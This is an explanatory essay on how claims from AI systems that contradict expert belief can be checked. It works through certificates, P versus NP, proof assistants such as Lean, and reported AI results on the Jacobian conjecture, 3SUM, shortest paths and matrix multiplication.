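# When an AI disagrees with experts: finding a conclusion versus checking it

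## Finding an answer versus checking one

AI dissent is an AI system's conclusion that contradicts what most experts in the field believe or do. It can concern a theorem, a drug dose or the effect of a tax. The experts did not find the conclusion, many of them think it is wrong, and they may be unable to follow the reasoning behind it. They can sometimes still settle whether it is right, because an answer that took enormous effort to find can take very little effort to check. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference in difficulty between producing a correct answer and confirming that a given answer is correct. The gap is wide in some fields and absent in others.

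In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It holds that the time to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, and researchers had derived many other results from it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. He had not verified the proof himself, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". He had decent grounds for this, because the proof came with a version for the proof-checking program Lean, Anthropic had released its own paper, and two outside researchers had already posted simpler arguments.

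Mathematicians now often accept results they have not understood. When OpenAI published hundreds of AI results on 6 October 2026, Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on a conjecture that one of the papers settled, but she could not read that paper without an AI's help.

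### Three ways to confirm a claim

A certificate is evidence, supplied with a claim, that lets someone confirm the claim quickly without redoing the search. Suppose a stranger claims that 8,051 is not prime and gives the factors 83 and 97 as a certificate. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the claim, regardless of how the stranger found the factors or whether the stranger is honest.

Without a certificate, somebody can check an answer by redoing the work and comparing results. That usually takes about as much effort as the original work and the same skill, which the experts may lack. Comparing is easy only when there is a trustworthy answer to compare with. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had language models mark answers to mathematics problems, then measured agreement with the true marks on a scale where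 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it was given the correct answer. A model roughly four hundred times larger, marking without the correct answer, reached 0.72. When an AI disagrees with experts, nobody has a trusted answer to compare with, since the experts' own answer is in dispute.

The remaining option is to wait and see whether the claim turns out to be right. Anyone can check a forecast of rain for tomorrow this way, without a certificate or any understanding of the model that produced it. But waiting can take a long time. To test a claim that a diet prevents heart disease, researchers have to follow people until some of them fall ill, then work out whether the diet was the reason.

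### P, NP and the delivery route

Computer scientists have an exact theory of certificates. A driver who has to visit twenty towns and come home might ask whether some round trip is shorter than 1,000 km. Starting from home, the driver can visit the other nineteen towns in 19! orders, but this counts each trip twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16, different trips. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need almost two years to test them all. But if somebody proposes a trip, the driver can check it by looking up twenty distances, adding them and comparing the total with 1,000 km.

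Some methods are faster than testing every trip. One from the 1960s builds long routes out of the best short ones, and for twenty towns it takes about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. But each extra town more than doubles the number of steps, so sixty towns take about 4 × 10^21, while the check grows only from twenty additions to sixty.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Written out, a question belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

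the answer for x is "yes" exactly when some certificate c, no longer than p(|x|), makes V(x, c) accept.

Here |x| is the length of the input. In the driver's case, x is the table of distances together with the 1,000 km limit, c is a list of the towns in order, and V adds up the distances. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker that can answer the question quickly can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether the reverse is also true, so that every question with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them.

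The P versus NP question was still open in early December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported that it was 55 years old and that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. Specialists agree far more on the likely answer than on when a proof will come. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was 96% confident that P ≠ NP. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis does not settle the question, because the new algorithm is faster than exponential time but still far slower than polynomial time.

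For problems like the driver's, then, the gap between finding and checking is a very well supported conjecture. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) overstates the case in calling generating a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many such problems. It is more convincing when it separates this computational gap from two others: people and language models often recognise a fact they could not have recalled, and can admire prose they could not have written. Even a proof might not change much in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, software could still handle the cases people actually have well.

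NP has limited use in arguments about AI. It is, by definition, the class of questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so its existence doesn't show that most questions belong to it. The definition doesn't cover a question like whether a diet lengthens life, because no given set of inputs determines the answer. Researchers dispute whether checking an answer is generally easier than finding one, and resolving P versus NP would not settle that dispute.

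### Claims about every case

"There is a trip under 1,000 km" is an existence claim, a claim that something with a stated property exists, so one example proves it. "No trip under 1,000 km exists" is a universal claim, a claim about every member of a class, in this case all 6 × 10^16 trips. Finding even a million trips of 1,200 km would not prove it.

Some maps allow a quicker proof. Every round trip uses two roads at each town, one to arrive and one to leave. So if the driver adds up the two shortest roads at every town and halves the total, no round trip can be shorter than the result. If the roads add up to 2,100 km, every trip is at least 1,050 km long, which proves the universal claim in forty additions. On another map, the same method might give a minimum of 900 km when the shortest trip is 1,030 km, which leaves open whether any trip is shorter than 1,000 km. No known kind of short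 certificate works for every map.

The class co-NP, the counterpart of NP, contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a quickly checkable certificate. "Is every trip at least 1,000 km long?" is in co-NP, since a single shorter trip proves the answer is "no". Whether NP and co-NP are the same class is also an open question. If P equalled NP, they would be the same, because an algorithm that answers a question quickly can answer the opposite question just as quickly by swapping "yes" and "no". A proof that NP and co-NP differ would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. The notes *Proof complexity, informally* trace a research programme that Cook and Reckhow built on this connection. Its question is whether any proof system can give a short proof of every tautology, a logical formula that is true whatever values its variables take. If no system can, NP and co-NP differ.

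This asymmetry affects how hard it is for an AI to win an argument. If experts hold a universal belief, a single counterexample refutes it and serves as its own certificate. An AI that makes a universal claim needs a proof. A delivery firm that advertises the shortest possible route claims both that a route of this length exists, which customers can check, and that no shorter one does, which they mostly cannot. P ≠ NP is also a universal claim. As Fortnow notes in his Computational Complexity post, proving it would require showing that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

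### What a proof assistant does

Mathematicians use proofs to establish universal claims, including claims about infinitely many things. A proof is a kind of certificate that is finite even when its subject is not, and in principle a reader can check it line by line without knowing how anyone thought of it. The question "Does this theorem have a formal proof shorter than a million lines?" has the same form as the driver's question. Fortnow recalls a joke based on this in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026): whoever proved P = NP would collect all seven of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes, by using the result to find the other six proofs.

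Published proofs skip many steps and rely on trained readers to fill them in. No mathematician can do that for every result they build on, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this habit a "trust bottleneck". A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. To use Lean, someone generally starts by writing the theorem as a formal statement. A person or an AI then writes a proof, usually with the help of automated routines that fill in tedious stretches. Lean expands this proof into a fully explicit argument, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed list of rules. The kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

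Because everything has to pass the kernel, a bad argument should fail even if the automated routines have bugs or the AI is guessing wildly. We still have to trust the kernel, the axioms it starts from, and the formal statement with its definitions. A company called Brilliant applies this principle in a public project, running since November 2026, in which AI agents work on P versus NP. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) sets out the project's entry rules. Lean has to build the proof in a fixed version of the software, and the kernel has to verify it a second time. The proof must establish exactly the statement on record, and it may use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

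A human reader still has to check that a formalisation is faithful, which means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the claim in ordinary words. For example, "There are infinitely many primes" can be formalised as "for every number n there is a prime p larger than n". The kernel can confirm a proof of that sentence, but it can't check whether the definition of "prime" matches what the author meant. If the definition accidentally included every odd number, the proof would be trivial and the kernel would still accept it. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), worries more about such mismatches than about bugs in Lean, though he expects some bugs to turn up as well.

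The length of a proof makes little difference to the software that checks it. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). A person reading one line a second without stopping would need about 200 days to finish, and would probably understand little more by the end. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but still expected an "arduous" journey from there to human understanding. Lean also doesn't rank theorems by interest. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that it will just as readily certify that 17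 plus 18 equals 35.

### Confounding and randomised trials

No kernel can check a claim about what a diet or a drug does to people. The evidence is usually an association, which can mislead because of confounding. Confounding is a false or distorted association between two things, produced by a third that affects both. Suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop a lung disease, and coffee has no effect on it. If 500 of 1,000 coffee drinkers smoke, about 55 coffee drinkers will develop the disease. If only 100 of 1,000 abstainers smoke, about 19 abstainers will. Coffee then appears to almost triple the risk. An analyst can correct this by comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, but only if somebody recorded who smoked.

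A randomised trial is an experiment that assigns treatments by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in treatment. If a coin toss had decided which of those 2,000 people drank coffee, each group would have contained about 300 smokers and about 37 cases of the disease. The coin also evens out influences that nobody measured or even suspected, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Trials take time and money, and they are impossible for some questions. Nobody can assign interest rates to countries by coin toss, for example. A trial report is also harder to check than a list of towns, because readers can recheck the arithmetic but must either trust that the investigators ran the trial as described or run another one.

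Readers can ask four questions about any case of AI dissent: what is the certificate, who can check it, how long does the check take, and what does a passed check leave open? For the delivery route, the certificate is a list of twenty towns in order, and anyone with a road atlas can check it in a few minutes. A passed check leaves open whether a shorter trip exists and whether the atlas is accurate.

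## The Jacobian conjecture: a counterexample anyone can check

A polynomial map turns a few numbers into the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another polynomial map reverses it by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y). Nothing can reverse the map that turns (x, y) into (x², y), because it sends both (3, y) and (−3, y) to (9, y).

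The Jacobian determinant of a map is calculated from its derivatives and measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. For (x², y) the determinant is 2x, which is zero along the line x = 0, where the map folds the plane over. For (x + y², y) it is 1 everywhere. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible within some small region around that point. Every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a determinant that is a non-zero constant, and in 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse is true. The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse.

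A map that is reversible near every point is not obviously reversible overall. If you wind tape around a pencil, each short piece lies flat, but the whole length covers the same spot several times. The conjecture is that no polynomial map with a constant non-zero determinant overlaps itself in this way, so one counterexample refutes it.

On 19 July 2026, the day of the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), he thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting the problem, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the match. The post contained a map that turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

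f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

### Working through the check

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, restated it in an earlier survey, *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture*. In his version, if two different inputs give the same output, the determinant must be zero somewhere. A counterexample therefore needs two different inputs with the same output and a determinant that is never zero.

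The inputs take a few lines of fractions. At (0, 0, −1/4) nearly everything vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. Then

f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The output is again (−1/4, 0, 0). A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives the same output. An inverse would have to send that point back to three different inputs, which no function can do.

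The determinant takes longer. It needs nine derivatives, one for each output and each input. Writing u for 1 + xy keeps them short:

| | Derivative in x | Derivative in y | Derivative in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 3yu²z + y³(6u + 1) | 3xu²z + y(12u² − 3u − 1) | u³ |
| f₂ | 3u(3u − 2)z + 6y²(3u − 1) | 27u² − 30u + 4 + 6x²uz | 3xu² |
| f₃ | 8 − 6u − 3x²z | −3x² | −x³ |

If the letters a to i stand for the nine entries, read row by row, the determinant is

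c(dh − eg) − f(ah − bg) + i(ae − bd).

In the expanded formula, x, y and z appear only in the combinations xy and x²z. Replacing xy with u − 1 and x²z with s leaves eleven kinds of term. The table lists how many of each kind come from the three parts of the formula.

| Term | From c(dh − eg) | From −f(ah − bg) | From i(ae − bd) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s²u⁴ | 18 | −27 | 9 | 0 |
| su⁵ | 90 | −135 | 45 | 0 |
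| su⁴ | −120 | 180 | −60 | 0 |
| su³ | 12 | −18 | 6 | 0 |
| su² | 0 | −9 | 9 | 0 |
| u⁶ | 108 | −162 | 54 | 0 |
| u⁵ | −270 | 405 | −135 | 0 |
| u⁴ | 174 | −261 | 87 | 0 |
| u³ | −14 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| u² | 0 | 15 | −15 | 0 |
| constant | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The 18 in the top row, for instance, comes from multiplying u³ by 6x²uz and 3x²z. Everything cancels except −2, so the determinant is −2 at every point. A patient student could do all this by hand in an afternoon. The Quantum Calculus blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* does both parts of the check in three lines of Mathematica code.

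None of this arithmetic depends on where the map came from. Fable could have reached it through a deep insight, a lucky guess or a chain of bad reasoning, and the determinant would still be −2. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, noted that week in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that nobody had made public Alpöge's prompts or the model's replies. There has also been a dispute over credit, which doesn't affect whether the conjecture is false. Adrian Vasiu has suggested that a draft he wrote with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber had entered AI training data.

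A quicker way to see that the map has no polynomial inverse is to factor f₃ as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen credits his former student Stefan Maubach with noticing this factorization. If a polynomial inverse existed, substituting it into f₃ would give a single variable, which is not the product of two non-constant polynomials. With this argument, readers don't need to find two inputs with the same output, but they still have to check the determinant.

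### Lean and Isabelle

The formal checks came within about a day. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, told Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that somebody had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry in a public archive of Isabelle proofs is dated 20 July. AI helped them write the proofs, which Isabelle then checked.

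For a calculation this short, a proof assistant mostly protects against slips. Once the nine derivatives are in place, it takes only three commands in Isabelle to prove that the determinant is −2. It is also easier than for most theorems to check that the formal statement matches the informal one, because a reader only has to inspect the definitions of a polynomial, a derivative, a constant determinant and an inverse. Ramos and colleagues also proved that their formal derivatives agree with the ordinary ones from calculus.

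They went beyond the original post by extending the result to every number of variables above three. They added variables that the map leaves unchanged, so the determinant stays at −2 and the colliding inputs still collide.

### What mathematicians had expected

Experts had not agreed that the conjecture was true, at least for three or more variables. Peter Woit of Columbia University wrote in *Proof of the Jacobian Conjecture* (2004) that, beyond two variables, "many people believe it is not even true". In a 2011 paper on the two-variable case, Edward Formanek saw strong evidence for the conjecture in two variables but not in more. The 2015 book *Single Digits*, in a passage that Harvard University's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* reproduces, said that the two-variable case was widely believed and that the higher cases were suspected to be false.

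This is a weak example of an AI disagreeing with experts, because the model settled an open question and many specialists would have guessed the answer correctly. It is a much better example of how finding a counterexample can be harder than checking it, since nobody had produced one in the 87 years since Keller posed the question.

A couple of days after the announcement, John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. As he recounts in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Claude replied that no counterexample existed and the problem was still open, and it asked for a source. It also said that opinion was divided, which fits the older evidence. The model's knowledge evidently predated the result. Asking for a source was reasonable, but anyone could have corrected the error without one by pasting in the three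 formulas and working out the determinant and two outputs. No equivalent calculation could correct a model that is out of date about a drug trial.

### Why a blind search would probably fail

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the verification "extremely quick" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He also thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map. The longest formula has degree seven, meaning that some of its terms multiply seven variables together, counting repeats. Its derivatives have degree six, and the determinant multiplies three derivatives, so in general it could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. (Tao's post has 1,299, an arithmetic slip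 that doesn't affect the argument.) Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

Counting equations doesn't prove that a search would fail. Many reversible maps satisfy equations like these, and patterns can make a search easier. In the worked check, the determinant had eleven kinds of term rather than 1,330, because the variables appear only as xy and x²z. Someone who had thought to try maps with that pattern would have faced a far smaller problem.

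In September, van den Essen derived a counterexample this way. He started with a third formula that factors, x + x²y + x³z, and looked for two other formulas that would make the determinant constant. He made the simplest choice at every step, and after a few pages of elementary algebra he arrived at a map with determinant −1/9. Rescaling its inputs and outputs gives Alpöge's map. The derivation shows that human methods could produce the counterexample. It is weaker evidence that people would soon have found it, because van den Essen had already seen the answer and took his starting formula from it. He writes that at first glance he had assumed a closely related starting point was too much to hope for.

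### Explanations that came afterwards

According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation one day after the announcement, and had found it with AI as well. What's new develops a version that needs little advanced geometry. Consider the cubic X³ − 6X² + 11X − 6, which equals (X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3). There are three ways to write it as a linear factor times a quadratic:

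(X − 1)(X² − 5X + 6), (X − 2)(X² − 4X + 3) and (X − 3)(X² − 3X + 2).

A map that multiplies a linear factor by a quadratic therefore sends three different inputs to the same cubic. But it is still reversible for small changes. If the cubic changes slightly, its three roots move slightly, and we can keep track of which one belonged to the linear factor. This works as long as the linear factor and the quadratic don't share a root, and Tao imposes an equation that guarantees they don't.

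That explains how a map can be reversible near every point and still send three inputs to one output. It isn't yet a counterexample, because the inputs are pairs of polynomials that satisfy certain equations, while the conjecture is about inputs x, y and z that can be chosen freely. Tao shows by direct calculation that, after one more well-chosen restriction, all the remaining pairs can be described by polynomial formulas in three free coordinates. He calls this step a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

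Other mathematicians soon found more counterexamples. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) describes a family that Gallagher published the day after Alpöge's post. For every whole number *n* of at least three, the family contains a map that sends *n* inputs to a typical output. Gao's own account, which builds on work by David Speyer, uses the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangents can pass through the same point, so a map that sweeps out the tangents reaches that point several times. The map's Jacobian determinant is zero only along the curve, and a change of variables moves those zeros to infinity.

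The original post contained none of this. Mathew told Roytburg that one can check that the map is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Andrew Blumberg of Columbia was harsher in remarks quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. He said the counterexample mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials", and that mathematicians had wanted to learn something from the answer. He has a point about the three formulas alone, but they gave other people something definite to explain, and much of the explanation came within days.

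### The two-variable case

The counterexample leaves the conjecture open in two variables, where experts had more confidence in it. Dropping a variable from Alpöge's map does not give a two-variable counterexample. For example, van den Essen found that the polynomial x + x²y can be one of the formulas in a three-variable counterexample, but an old theorem rules it out for two variables because its degree, three, is prime. Gao notes that an earlier result confirms the two-variable conjecture for all maps up to degree 100. Someone could still find a counterexample of higher degree, and it would probably be easy to check too.

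A proof would be harder to check than a counterexample. In 2004 Carolyn Dean of the University of Michigan believed she had proved the two-variable conjecture. Her colleague Mel Hochster wrote, in a message that Agol (2004) posted online as *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, that at least five incorrect proofs had already been published, so he had spent about a hundred hours checking every detail of Dean's argument. He declared it correct, but Dean later found a hole in it.

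## Matrix multiplication and 3SUM: overturned expectations in computer science

Computer scientists have long believed that some ordinary problems have no algorithm much faster than the textbook one. Such a belief is a claim about every possible algorithm, so one fast algorithm refutes it. But an algorithm takes more checking than the three formulas that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, because someone has to show that it gives the right answer on every input and always finishes in the stated time. In October 2026, an algorithm that Claude had found refuted two such beliefs. In November, by contrast, OpenAI proved that no algorithm can multiply matrices as fast as many researchers had expected.

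### Two problems that seemed stuck

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. In the list −7, −4, 1, 3, 5, 9, for example, −4, 1 and 3 add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then takes each number in turn, adding it to the smallest and largest numbers in the list. Whenever the total is above zero, the method replaces the larger number with the next one down, and whenever the total is below zero, it replaces the smaller number with the next one up. This takes at most n moves for each of the n numbers, or about n² steps in all.

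The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of towns on a map of n towns. The textbook method checks, for each town, whether going through it shortens any of the n² journeys, which takes about n³ steps.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports that decades of work on both problems had sped up the algorithms only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^1.99 steps, or with any other exponent below 2. The shortest-paths hypothesis is the same claim with 3 in place of 2.

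Researchers used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) describes an example from 1995, in which a long rod has to pass through small holes in three parallel walls. The rod gets through only if three holes, one in each wall, lie on a straight line. If the walls are evenly spaced, the position of the middle hole must be the average of the other two, so the puzzle amounts to a 3SUM problem. A fast algorithm for the rod problem would give one for 3SUM, so anyone who believed the 3SUM hypothesis had to believe that the rod problem also takes about n² steps.

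The main evidence for the hypotheses was that many capable people had tried and failed to beat the textbook methods. There were also some signs that the problems were easier than they looked. A "yes" answer to 3SUM has an obvious certificate, the three numbers themselves. In 2016 researchers showed that a "no" answer also has a certificate, which takes about n^1.5 steps to check, faster than anyone could then find the answer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that nobody knows of comparable certificates for some other famous hard problems, which their result does not affect.

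### What Claude found

An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard to solve. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It produced 16 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) with no human input.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both 3SUM and shortest paths into a question about overlaps. Suppose N hosts and N guests each speak some of D languages, where D is much smaller than N, and we want to know how many languages certain pairs have in common. Counting for one pair takes D steps, so counting for N²/√D pairs one at a time takes N²√D steps. Multiplying two matrices fills in the whole table of N² pairs at once, which takes about N² steps with the best methods. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is fewer than the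 number of entries in the table.

It builds on an identity that Schönhage published in 1981 and a matrix algorithm that Coppersmith based on it a year later. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give a version that is easy to check. Each entry in the table is a sum of products, such as p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ when there are two languages. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then, for any x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃, the sum p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ equals

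(x₁ + p₁)(y₁ + q₁) + (x₁ + p₂)(y₂ + q₂) + (x₁ + p₃)(y₃ + q₃)

+ (x₂ − p₁)y₁ + (x₂ − p₂)y₂ + (x₂ − p₃)y₃ − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃).

If p₁ and p₂ are 2 and 3, q₁ and q₂ are 4 and 5, and every x and y is 1, the seven products give 15 + 24 − 8 − 1 − 2 + 1 − 6 = 23, which equals 2 × 4 + 3 × 5.

This uses seven multiplications to do the work of two, but the values of x and y can be chosen freely. Karingula and Lovett choose them so that the first six products also serve many other entries. A block of k × 6^(k−1) entries needs only 6^k shared products, plus a seventh product of its own for each entry. If k is 600, that is one shared product per hundred entries, so each entry takes 1.01 multiplications rather than two. For more than two languages, the algorithm repeats this method on blocks of the matrices.

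Coppersmith's method computes the whole table in this way. Claude's algorithm skips every product that no wanted entry needs. This obviously includes the private products of unwanted entries, but the skipped shared products are harder to count, and most of the proof is devoted to showing that there are enough of them.

The resulting algorithms solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in about n^2.9995. We know they are faster only because there is a proof, since nobody can confirm the improvement by timing the algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say that the constant factors are enormous, and even without them, n² is only 1.7% larger than n^1.9992 when n is a billion.

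### From Claude's algorithm to a five-page explanation

Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation, and gave them access to the public version of Claude. They were unusually well prepared to judge it because they had already tried to prune matrix algorithms in a similar way and failed, using other identities, including the better-known ones of Coppersmith and Winograd. The identity that worked has fewer terms, and its products are shared in a convenient pattern.

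Their paper keeps the core of Claude's algorithm but changes the presentation and the numbers. Published reductions were enough to connect the algorithm to the wider family of problems, so they left out Claude's own method, leaving readers less new material to check. They also extended the result to a data structure that answers questions about single pairs as they arrive.

After the paper was finished, Anthropic used an internal model to verify the paper's main results in Lean. The Lean version covers the new running times for 3SUM and shortest paths, and every earlier result that those proofs depend on. Anthropic's list of formalised theorems does not include the data structure or the versions for arbitrary real numbers.

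On 14 October, Karingula and Lovett published a version of the central matrix algorithm that took seven pages to explain, where the original took about 18. They had used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications, then checked and refined the proof with help from OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Their exponents are weaker, but this hardly matters because any improvement would refute the hypothesis.

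In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) solved 3SUM in about five pages by a different method, which adds numbers without carrying. In binary, for example, 5 is 0101 and 10 is 1010. They have no 1 in the same place, so their sum, 1111, contains exactly the 1s of both numbers. Adding such numbers is the same as combining sets, and an older method for combining sets can easily skip unwanted results. Most pairs of numbers do have a 1 in the same place, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random and repeats this until the right pair has probably had no 1s in the same place on at least one attempt.

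This version has a small chance of giving a wrong answer and doesn't solve shortest paths. But it also works for finding five, seven or any larger odd number of entries that add up to zero, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not do. Chan and colleagues mention that somebody had already posted a Lean-verified, AI-generated solution online that seemed to use the same idea but came with no human-written explanation.

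Fischer writes that the arguments connecting 3SUM to other problems are still correct after the refutation, but they no longer give a reason to think those problems are hard. Many of the results that several of his colleagues had planned to teach that autumn had "disappeared overnight". He proposes replacing 3SUM with the problem of finding four or more evenly spaced numbers in a set. The proof about the rod then works almost unchanged with four walls.

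Researchers also held the hypotheses less firmly than it might sound. Fischer treats them as guides to where not to look for faster algorithms, and he thinks their truth matters less than whether they mark the limits of current techniques. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that they "were made to be tested", and they count the refutation as a success for the field.

### A faster way to multiply matrices

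The direct way to multiply two n-by-n matrices is to multiply each row of one by each column of the other, which takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications rather than eight. His method also works when the four entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Each doubling of n therefore multiplies the work by seven rather than eight, so the total grows as about n^2.81.

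The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest exponent that algorithms for multiplying two n × n matrices can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries to write down. By 2026, successive refinements had lowered the upper bound to about 2.3712. Aaronson often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. He was sceptical because he had not seen a strong argument for 2, though he had no strong argument for a larger value either.

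OpenAI lowered the upper bound to 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. The proof used an abstract theory of Strassen's to show that suitable algorithms must exist, without constructing one.

Within the month, other researchers supplied what was missing. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) rewrites the proof and extends it from the complex numbers to every field (a number system with the usual four operations). *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) both give explicit algorithms.

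Pass's construction shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and P₃. We can instead multiply A by the two combinations P₁ − zP₂ and P₂ − zP₃, where z is the variable. Then

A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) = AP₁ − z²AP₃,

because the middle terms cancel. With a longer chain, the last term has a higher power of z, and eventually the two products on the right no longer overlap. We can then read off AP₁ and work out the other products from it one at a time. In general, c multiplications give c + 1 products.

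That isn't yet a saving, because the combinations are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But a long enough chain leaves a gap between the two products on the right, and Pass adapts a trick of OpenAI's to fit the middle part of one more product into it. Now c multiplications give c + 2 results, and the gain outweighs the extra length. After several more steps, Pass obtains algorithms with any exponent above

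(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

| c | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

This is no better than the direct method at c = 2, but it beats the previous record at c = 10. When c is very large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", the field's word for a method that would be useful only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever have.

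### An algorithm needs a proof too

No amount of testing can establish the upper bound, because a faster algorithm has to work for every pair of matrices of every size.

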